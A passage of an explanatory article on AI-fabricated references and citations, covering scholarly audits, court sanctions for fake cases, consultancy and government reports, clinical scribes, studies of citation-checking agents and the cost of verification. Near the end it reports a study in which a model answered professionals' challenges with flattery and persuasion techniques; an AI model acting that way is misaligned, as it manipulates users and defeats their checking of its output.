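Hosseini told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are only the "tip of the iceberg", and that AI causes a bigger problem when it misdescribes real references or chooses them with a bias. None of these audits looked for either of these.

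### Why print can get worse while models get better

The best recent models hardly ever invented a reference when Queen and Zou had them write short literature reviews, yet every audit shows more fabricated references in print. Both can be true, because the rate in print depends on more than the models:

share fabricated in print = *a* × *f* × *u*

Here *a* is the share of references that authors take from an assistant, *f* is the share of those that the assistant fabricated, and *u* is the share of fabrications that nobody removes. If authors take 2% of their references from an assistant that fabricates 20% of them, and 80% of the fabrications remain, then 0.32% of references in print are fabricated. If a better assistant fabricates only 5%, but authors use it for 15% of their references and 80% of the fabrications still remain, the rate rises to 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but use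 of AI did grow quickly in the years that the audits cover.

Published papers also lag behind the models. A paper that appeared in February 2026, at the end of the *Lancet* audit, probably reached the journal between August and November 2025, and its references may have been collected months before that. Queen and Zou's newest models date from September 2026. Journal articles written with their help will mostly appear in 2027, so no audit yet shows how those models have affected the literature.

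Authors don't all use the best models either. Some use free or smaller ones, or work with search switched off, and some of the newer models that Queen and Zou tested still fabricated references. The type of tool also matters. Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two search tools built for academic literature, and found no fabricated ones. Such tools can use ordinary code to confirm that every cited paper is among the search results. The sample is small, but switching from a general chatbot to a tool of this kind might help an author more than waiting for the next model.

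Fabricated references can also spread through copying. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent works only because other papers cite them. Tay reports a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them. An assistant that searches the web could find these nonexistent works in a database and cite them, and searching that database again would appear to confirm that they exist.

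## What unchecked text has cost in courts, consulting and government

Court cases are the best record of what happens when a professional signs text that nobody has checked. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the citations in a brief. If one is fabricated, whoever signed the brief has to explain it to a judge, who can impose a penalty and usually gives reasons in writing. A fabricated reference in a journal article can go unnoticed for years because few readers look up the works it cites.

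### *Mata v. Avianca*

In 2023 two New York lawyers were fighting the airline Avianca's attempt to get their client's injury claim dismissed. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and the volume and page number given for it led to a different case. The brief also listed a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, on the panel that supposedly decided *Varghese*, as his colleague Jennifer Walker Elrod recalled in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026).

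When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers who had cited them defended the citations and submitted copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written both the citations and the copies, so the copies could not confirm that the cases were real.

Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and penalized them more for defending the original mistake than for making it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts now quote his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

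### What the database counts

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, put the total at 712 in December 2025, when five or six new cases were arriving each day. By 23 November 2026 it was 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

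Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and broke down the US entries.

| US entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 (59%) |
| Involving a lawyer | 587 (39%) |
| Lawyer entries with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyer entries with a fine or other payment | 158 |
| Median payment | $3,000 |
| Largest payment | $110,204 |

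Most entries therefore don't concern lawyers, and most of the entries about lawyers record no professional sanction. But the number involving lawyers has risen from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

People without a lawyer have the most to gain from a free assistant but are the least able to catch its mistakes, because many can't afford the commercial databases that lawyers use and some don't know that an assistant can invent a case. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), calls it a scandal that these tools have failed so many people and hurt their cases. In June 2023, a Maine court dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited two invented cases, and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's fees and costs.

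The problem seems to have begun to shrink in 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first part of the fourth, and attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The counts for recent quarters may still rise, because Charlotin adds old decisions as they turn up. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 cases logged for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions probably date from earlier months.

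These counts don't show how risky it is to file an unchecked AI draft, because nobody knows how many such drafts there are. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares 955 known US cases with the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or about one in 40,000. As Clio, a legal software company, points out, the 955 include only the hallucinations that somebody caught. The 40 million also include every lawsuit in which nobody used AI.

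Counts for other countries depend heavily on the search method. Law360 Canada reports that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched only published judgments from England and Wales in 2026 and found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

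### From a reminder to a suspension

Some lawyers receive only a reminder. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that told a creditor's lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", though a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Other judges have been much stricter. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

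The largest US payment in the database comes from an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The database's dollar figures can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. After the fake cases came to light, the lawyers deleted them from the brief but left in the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported, which the court called a coverup.

How a lawyer responds when fake citations are discovered can matter as much as the error. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer noticed fake citations before a hearing, said nothing to the court and later blamed an intern. The disciplinary judge suspended the lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. The judges wrote that a lighter penalty might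 have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they asked to correct their brief.

### How judges now describe the duty to check

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a trial judge ordered a law firm to pay about $33,000 in fees because one of its lawyers had sued without properly investigating the client's claims. The firm appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and won in February 2026. But the appeals judges had found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the firm's reply brief, which another of its lawyers had signed.

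The brief attributed the fabricated quotations to real sources, including well-known Supreme Court decisions. It also stated that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty, when that decision had upheld it. Anyone who checked only whether the cited cases existed would have found nothing wrong. According to Elrod, hallucinations in court filings now often take this form, which is harder to recognize than an invented case.

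When asked to explain, the lawyer said the quotations came from publicly available versions of the cases and named several databases. The judges searched the case summaries in three of them and found none of the quotations. The lawyer didn't admit to using AI until the court asked directly, and then said it had only helped to organize the arguments. The court didn't believe this and imposed a $2,500 penalty, adding that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

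The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many commenters pointed out that existing rules already require accurate filings, and the court dropped the proposal. In *Fletcher* it applied those existing rules and said that ignorance of the risk, if it was ever an excuse, no longer is. At least one state has written the duty into its court rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the amended rules require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

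In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Farris* that lawyers must verify what they submit "no matter the tools attorneys use", as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank. The lawyer in the case had used CoCounsel, a legal assistant from Thomson Reuters, so buying a specialist product doesn't shift that duty to the seller. The ruling is consistent with evidence Magesh and Surani reported two years earlier that legal research tools with retrieval also hallucinate.

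On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court addressed a brief in a criminal appeal that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted checking too little and couldn't explain where the cases came from, but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court didn't decide whether AI was used. It struck the citations and the arguments that went with them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, because the lawyer had to check the cases either way.

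This approach is useful in practice because courts often can't find out how a fake got into a brief. For 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Charlotin's database lists the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". Of the entries that name a tool, about half involve ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 involve products sold to lawyers. The uncertainty also affects the counts. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that another incident tracker had listed *State v. Smith* as a documented AI failure, although the court made no such finding.

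### How often models invent cases

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, three Princeton researchers (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT invents cases and how well AI agents can catch the invented ones. For the first question, they took court filings known to contain hallucinations and worked out what prompts might have produced them. They gave 92 such prompts to eight models released between late 2023 and late 2025, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page number to another.

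About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for an early version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain one or two fakes on average. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. The study did not count real cases cited for claims they do not support, so the full error rates are higher.

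GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and newer models may do much better. *NitiBench+* (2026), published in November, tested 33 models on citing Thai legislation from memory. All 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none of the sections they cited, while some small open models invented up to about a quarter. Legislation is probably easier than case law, though, because a country has a limited number of statutes and lawyers cite the important sections constantly, whereas American courts have issued millions of opinions, most of them obscure. The Thai result is therefore weak evidence that the same models would cite American cases reliably.

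### How well agents catch them

To test automatic checking, the Princeton researchers built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short legal texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and planted errors in half of them. Language models wrote the other 300 texts, which summarize rulings, and most of these summaries are wrong. The errors are of five kinds. A database lookup is enough to show that a case doesn't exist or has the wrong name, but someone has to open the opinion to catch a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misstated ruling.

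The agents could search CourtListener and the web. The table gives the share of each kind of error that three of them caught.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Name and citation don't match | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Misstated ruling | 83% | 66% | 60% |

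Overall, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors as an agent and 58.2% without search. But only 40.8% of its flags were correct, so a lawyer using it would spend more time on false alarms than on real errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Errors are far more common in these excerpts than in a typical brief, so a larger share of flags would be wrong in ordinary use.

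The perfect scores on nonexistent cases also call for some caution, because the researchers invented those citations using series of law reports that don't exist. A fake with a plausible volume number in a real series would be harder to distinguish from a real case that is missing from CourtListener, the free archive. About a tenth of the real citations in the original briefs were missing from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of such citations as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

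Page numbers were the hardest because many free copies of opinions omit them, while Westlaw and LexisNexis, which include them, charge for access. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one tribunal there remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". An American litigant without a subscription can't always do that. Princeton CITP therefore recommends that courts publish their opinions free and in full, warn self-represented litigants about hallucinations, and consider screening filings automatically when they arrive.

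The agents did find more than ten mistakes human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659", so they are worth running on a draft if somebody then reads the cases. Even both checks together may miss faults unrelated to citations. Hicks cites a test in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions a court had since set aside.

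### Consultants and public bodies

Unlike a court filing, a consultant's report has no opposing lawyer to check its footnotes. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report it had paid Deloitte A$440,000 to write. The report reviewed the system used to penalize welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on welfare law, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. It also misdescribed a court case about welfare debts and included an invented quotation from the judgment. Both Deloitte and the department had reviewed the report before publication and missed these errors.

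Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to refund part of the fee, according to the news report that Willison quotes. A corrected version replaced the faulty references and amended the account of the court case, but left the findings and recommendations unchanged. That may have been justified, but if no finding depended on the missing sources, Deloitte had no reason to cite them, and any finding that did depend on them needed new support as well as a corrected reference.

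Expertise in AI does not prevent hallucinations either. In June 2026, Hale reported hallucinations in a publication about AI from KPMG, another of the largest consulting firms (*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*). The article also includes GPTZero's warning that hallucinated citations are increasing. GPTZero has an interest in making this claim because it sells software that looks for them, but the audits of scholarly papers found the same trend.

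Governments have made similar mistakes. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or semi-official publications, including one in South Africa. Like the court cases, these are only the ones somebody noticed, and most government reports get much less scrutiny than a legal brief.

In 2026, a senior British crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent in the High Court. According to the *Guardian* report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. The two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory. A rule against drafting with chatbots would not have prevented this, because search engines now show AI-written answers to people who didn't ask for them.

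In the other case, a police officer was preparing a statement about how a violent crime had affected the victim. The officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the "most tear-jerking" version, one that would secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. According to Bot Mutiny, the *Guardian* reports that the officer no longer works on the front line.

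### Clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI "scribes", which listen to an appointment and draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor who signs the note is responsible for it, and the next doctor may base a prescription on it. An audit in Ontario found that scribes intended for the province's doctors had produced incorrect and incomplete information and, in some cases, hallucinations, according to a CBC report reposted under *#aihallucinations* (2026). The errors emerged while the province was choosing which products to buy, so they don't indicate how often signed notes contain mistakes.

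In a Yale study from the same month, described in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), first-year medical students revised their own notes with the help of AI drafts. The quality of their notes generally held up, but the AI drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Two-thirds of the students found the drafts helpful as a starting point, and 21% thought the tool might make it harder to learn to write a good note.

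Those percentages are shares of students, so they don't give an error rate for notes. To measure that rate, a hospital would have to compare a known number of signed notes with recordings of the appointments, counting omissions separately from false additions. A doctor who reads the draft straight after the appointment can catch both kinds of error from memory. A few weeks later, an invented symptom may still look odd to someone who knows the patient, but without a recording nobody will notice that the note should have said the cough had lasted three months.

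## Deciding whether an assistant is worth using for a given job

Someone who has read about these fines and refunds might conclude that a tool which sometimes makes things up is useless for serious writing. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. An assistant's false claims look like its true ones, so a reader can't tell which to check.
2. The author answers for every claim, whatever drafted it.
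3. Checking every claim takes time, perhaps as much as the assistant saved.
4. People check less carefully as errors become rarer, so better models don't remove the danger.

If all four premises hold, an assistant saves time only for authors who skip checks they should make. The evidence is much stronger for some of the premises than for others.

### Testing the premises

People seem to be poor at spotting false claims. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people judged AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. They caught 36.7% of the AI's mistakes when working alone, but only 20.6% when an AI assistant helped them check. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% alone, 61.7% and 64.5% with two different assistants), because the help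 improved their other judgements.

It's unclear from Illingworth's account whether the mistakes were in the answers people were checking or in the assistant's advice about them. If they were in the advice, these were cases the assistant also got wrong, and people may be better at catching ordinary errors. Either way, asking a second chatbot is a poor substitute for checking a source.

Invented details can be especially hard to notice when they improve the text. In *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of what keeps people from using AI at work, a health professional describes AI-written notes that reported a three-day rise in a patient's urine output that had never happened. The invented rise made the case make more medical sense, so a colleague looking for something odd would have found nothing.

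False claims look like true ones on the page, but a catalogue search usually exposes a fabricated reference. False claims are hardest to spot when the writer has nothing to compare the text with or lacks the background to judge it. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* points out that someone who doesn't know what a sound legal or technical answer looks like can't judge whether the output is strong or weak, and may not notice when it has failed.

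Courts hold lawyers responsible for their work whichever tool they used, and most researchers accept the same responsibility. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations in computer science, surveyed 94 researchers, and 86 said that authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations. Only 2% named the developers of AI tools. Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the work of checking AI output the "verification burden". In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), she connects it to a problem that the engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which automation takes over practical control of a task while a person remains responsible for the result.

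Checking an assistant's work takes time, but it doesn't usually seem to use up all the time saved. Carey (2026) reports in *Report Finds AI Is Saving Workers 12 Hours a Week* that British workers said they saved 12 hours a week with AI and spent 6.3 of them giving it context, supervising it and fixing its errors. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports a Workday survey in which rework took nearly 40% of the time saved. Workday and Glean, the company behind the British figures, both sell software to employers, and people are not very good at estimating hours they didn't spend. Still, the press reported both surveys as bad news, even though workers in them kept roughly half the time saved or more.

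Controlled studies show that an AI assistant's effect on productivity depends on the task. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) compares two of them. In one, an AI assistant made customer support staff about 14% more productive on average and helped novices most. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They used tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure no longer describes AI coding. Still, it makes sense that AI helped more with the support tasks, because they were standardized and their results were easy to judge, unlike the programming tasks.

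Feigh adds a reason why checking can take a long time. Writers generally know when a draft is good enough, but when to stop checking is "less obvious" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*), because the checker doesn't know whether any errors remain or what they would look like.

The last premise, that people check less as errors become rarer, is plausible but has the weakest support. Many people don't check. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Tay's figure of 41.5% for researchers who paste in reference entries unchecked comes from the *GhostCite* survey, in which 17.3% of AI users also said they cite papers that AI suggests without reading them.

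Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because 41.3% of the AI users in the same survey said they see hallucinated references often or very often. Axios mentions March 2026 research with a different explanation, that service workers failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. None of these studies experimentally varied the error rate and measured how carefully people checked, which would settle the matter.

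### The chance of one fabrication among many references

For *n* references, each with an independent chance *p* of being fabricated, the chance that at least one is fabricated is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 50 references and a 1% rate, the chance is about 39%. The table's last column gives the chance for someone who writes 20 such documents, or 1,000 references in all.

| Chance that a reference is fabricated | At least one in 50 | At least one in 1,000 |
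|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 39% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |

An author who wants the chance for one document to be below 1% needs a fabrication rate of about one in 5,000. Checking is a much quicker way to get close to that than waiting for a better model. A check that catches 95% of fabrications turns a 1% rate into 0.05%, and the chance of a fabrication in the finished document falls from 39% to 2.5%. (Because real fabrications cluster, the true chance for a typical document is lower.)

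One could argue that the problem is fading and that the top of this table is out of date. Some of the newest models that Queen and Zou tested hardly ever invented a reference, and the academic search tools that Tay checked invented none. Two 2024 studies that Tay cites found essentially none from two other such tools, Elicit and SciSpace. Tay's main remaining worry is misattributed claims.

Axios argues that rarer errors are not reassuring, because people might stop checking altogether if AI is accurate often enough, and plausible mistakes will then get through. It gives two examples of people who knew the risk better than most. The *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI affects our grasp of reality, and a reporter who covered AI lost a job after publishing quotations that an AI had hallucinated.

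Suppose a better model cuts the rate of fabricated references from 1% to 0.1%, and authors respond by no longer checking. One in 1,000 references in the finished text will then be fabricated. The old text had a lower rate only if its authors caught more than 90% of fabrications. Many authors caught far less than that, so their finished text will contain fewer fabrications even without checking. But a law firm that looked up every case and caught 99% of the fakes will have ten times as many fabrications in its briefs if it stops checking.

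So the optimists are probably right about the average document, and the pessimists about the most careful authors, whose work is often the most important. The calculation also leaves out how people respond to better tools. They may take on more work and trust the tools with more serious jobs, in which a single error does more harm.

### Two worked examples

An author can compare ways of working by adding up the time spent writing, the time spent checking, and the expected loss from errors that remain. The expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it would do, measured here in time. The figures below are invented for illustration, except for one taken from research on misquotation.

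A routine email takes ten minutes to write by hand and three with an assistant. It contains a date, a place and a name, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and a mistake takes 20 minutes to sort out. Sent unchecked, the assistant's email takes 3.6 minutes on average, including time spent fixing mistakes. Comparing the three facts with a calendar brings the total to four minutes, even if it catches every mistake, so the check isn't quite worth making. But if one of the three facts is a price, and quoting the wrong one would take ten hours to sort out, the unchecked email takes 9.4 minutes on average, hardly less than writing it by hand, while the checked one still takes four.

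For example, a literature review might have 50 references, each supporting one claim. Writing it by hand takes 60 hours, and the author seriously misstates 8% of the sources, the average that Baethge and Jergas found in medical articles. An assistant drafts it in ten hours, with 1% of the references fabricated and 10% of the claims misattributed. The author loses the equivalent of 100 hours in corrections and reputation for each fabricated reference, and ten hours for each misattributed claim. Looking up each reference takes three minutes and catches 95% of the fabrications. Reading the relevant part of a source takes half an hour, and doing so for all of them reduces misattributed claims to 2%.

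| Way of working | Hours of work | Expected loss in hours | Total | Total if only 0.1% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Assistant, no checks | 10 | 100 | 110 | 65 |
| Assistant, every reference looked up | 12.5 | 52.5 | 65 | 63 |
| Assistant, every reference looked up and read | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 48 |

By these figures, using an unchecked draft is worse than writing by hand, while a fully checked draft takes half as many hours in total. In the last column, where a better model rarely fabricates references, looking them up saves only about two hours, but reading them still saves 15. An author whose assistant never invents a paper therefore still has most of the checking to do.

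The ranking depends on the assumptions. Reading a source prevents an average loss of 48 minutes (8% of ten hours), so it saves time only if it takes less than that. The table also leaves out what the author learns from 60 hours with the literature, which a doctoral student may need more than the finished review.

Another weakness is that the author decides how serious an error would be. If a misattributed claim in a review leads a doctor to prescribe the wrong dose, the patient suffers most of the harm, and an author who considers only their own time will check too little.

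### Work passed on to colleagues

The same thing happens inside offices, where the sender saves time and the recipient does the checking. In September 2025, researchers from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to finish it. Fortune (2025) reports that 40% of the 1,150 American employees they surveyed had come across some in the past month. The researchers used these employees' salaries and the time they spent on it to estimate a cost of $186 a month per employee, or over $9 million a year for an organization of 10,000.

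Those two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies just to employees who receive workslop. If it applied to all 10,000, the annual cost would be about $22 million. The Guardian reported a later version of the estimate, in which each affected employee loses 3.4 hours a month and the annual cost is $8.1 million. If 40% of the staff lose 3.4 hours each, the average across all staff is about 80 minutes a month, or less than 1% of a full-time job.

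Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that the survey can't show a loss of productivity. People sent each other bad work before AI, and somebody who now sends a poor AI report might otherwise have written a poor one. The survey also asked about bad AI work but not about good AI work or time saved. Both criticisms are sound. The $9 million is an estimate of the value of time spent on poor work that people believed to be AI-generated, and the benefits of AI might be worth more or less than that.

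The survey in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) is stronger evidence that senders know they are sending poor work. In it, 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they send to colleagues is unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. People have little reason to exaggerate that. A newer survey by BetterUp and Stanford found that 55% of Canadian desk workers had sent workslop.

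Niederhoffer and colleagues mostly blame management. In their survey, 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. People who felt competent with the tools and in control of them were half as likely to produce workslop. These are correlations from a single survey, and Robichaux, a co-author, is chief executive of a company that sells employers help with such problems. Still, telling employees to use AI everywhere without setting aside time for checking seems likely to produce workslop.

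### Use has grown anyway

If fear of hallucination were keeping people away from AI, it ought to show in the figures for use, and it doesn't. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that language models played some part in 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025. They started from 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became much more common after ChatGPT came out. From the trend before 2023, they calculated how many papers would have contained these words without AI, and then worked out how many AI-assisted papers would account for the excess. For the single word "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts instead of the expected 33%, the answer is at least 25%:

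(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

Larger sets of words give higher and more accurate estimates of how many papers were written with AI assistance. For full papers, the estimate rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, the same years in which fabricated references became a scandal. In astronomy, a similar method gives 87% for the first half of 2026, according to *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026).

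The method can't distinguish a paper that a model drafted from one that it proofread, and it works only if people haven't started using these words more themselves. Surveys give broadly similar results, though. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents were using language models for help with writing by mid-2025. *AI saves workers 11 hours, but botsitting eats gains* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 87% of 6,000 office workers who use digital tools use AI at work, and 75% say it makes them more productive.

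People use AI while distrusting it. In the *GhostCite* survey, 87% of the researchers who answered the question use AI tools for research, and 77% of all respondents call hallucinated citations a major problem or a critical crisis. The AI users seem somewhat cautious in how they use the tools. Most have AI polish difficult paragraphs or proofread the final draft, although 29% use it on almost every sentence. Nearly all the astronomers who declare AI use say they used it for grammar, clarity or language. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, several people said they avoid relying on AI for particular kinds of facts.

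Worry about accuracy therefore seems to have changed how people use AI more than whether they use it. It may still keep some people away, which these surveys could miss because they mostly asked users what they do rather than asking non-users why they abstain. Other motives also matter a great deal. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers had AI help in 2025, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. A researcher who struggles with English gains more from an assistant than a fluent one does, though both face the same danger of an invented reference.

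### Matching the check to the job

An assistant is most useful where mistakes do little harm or are easy to detect. Someone who knows the subject should decide how much checking a job needs, because a request that is safe for an expert can be dangerous for a beginner.

| Job | Likely fault | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, questions, search terms | Leads that go nowhere | None until somebody wants to use one |
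| Polishing the author's own text | A changed meaning or a lost qualification | Compare it with the original |
| Routine messages | A wrong name, date or price | Reread it, and look up anything that involves money or a promise |
| Summary of a document, for the author's own use | Omissions and overstatement | Open the passage before relying on a point |
| Literature review or client report | Misattributed claims, and some bad references | Look up every reference, and read the source for every claim that matters |
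| Court filing, patient's record, official advice | Any of these, with harm to other people | All of the above, by someone qualified to judge the result and with time to do it |

If nobody available can carry out the check in the right-hand column, the assistant is the wrong tool for that job, however good the model is. Asking the assistant to defend its answer does not replace that check. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals from the Boston Consulting Group challenged AI output they believed was wrong, and the model often responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques.

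### A workable rule for disclosure and checking

Relying only on people to disclose AI use has not worked well. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which 76 disclosed using AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on the subject. Authors have a reason not to disclose it. Tangermann's *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (2026) describes experiments in which supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had.

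Co-workers seem to care more about checking than about disclosure. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees what they consider good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 whose answers they analysed, 64% said the sender should read and verify the work first, and 12% said the sender should disclose the use of AI. The question was open-ended, so the other 88% didn't necessarily oppose disclosure, but 5% rejected the idea or thought that failing to use AI was the real lapse. A few objected to notes that say "please verify", because the recipient then has to do the checking that the sender skipped.

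A rule based on these answers would apply to every document, with or without AI, so that honest users don't stand out. It would contain:

- **A name.** One person answers for the document and can explain any claim in it without referring to the assistant.
- **A level of checking**, set by what the document could damage. A second AI's approval doesn't count as a check, but a database record does.
- **A short statement** of what the assistant did, what the author checked and against what, and what is still unchecked.
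- **Limits on input**, so that confidential material stays out of tools the organization hasn't approved.
- **Time.** Whoever assigns the work allows hours for checking it.

The statement can be brief:

> Claude drafted sections 2 and 3 from the six attached reports. I compared every figure and quotation with the reports. I have not checked the population estimates in section 3, so they aren't ready to use yet.

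A recipient can act on that, whereas "AI-assisted" gives them nothing to act on.

Organizations are most likely to neglect the time that checking takes. Tate and Yang (2026), in *Like drinking from a firehose*, argue that a nominal human reviewer is not enough, and that an organization has to design and budget for real oversight. They warn that overloaded experts may resign and leave the reviewing to junior colleagues who trust the output more. Fahn and Li suggest specifying what a correct result looks like before the AI produces anything. For a report, that could mean agreeing on the permitted sources. They also suggest rewarding people who catch subtle errors. A manager who counts only finished pages will get more pages, but will undervalue the person who spent an afternoon finding one false figure.
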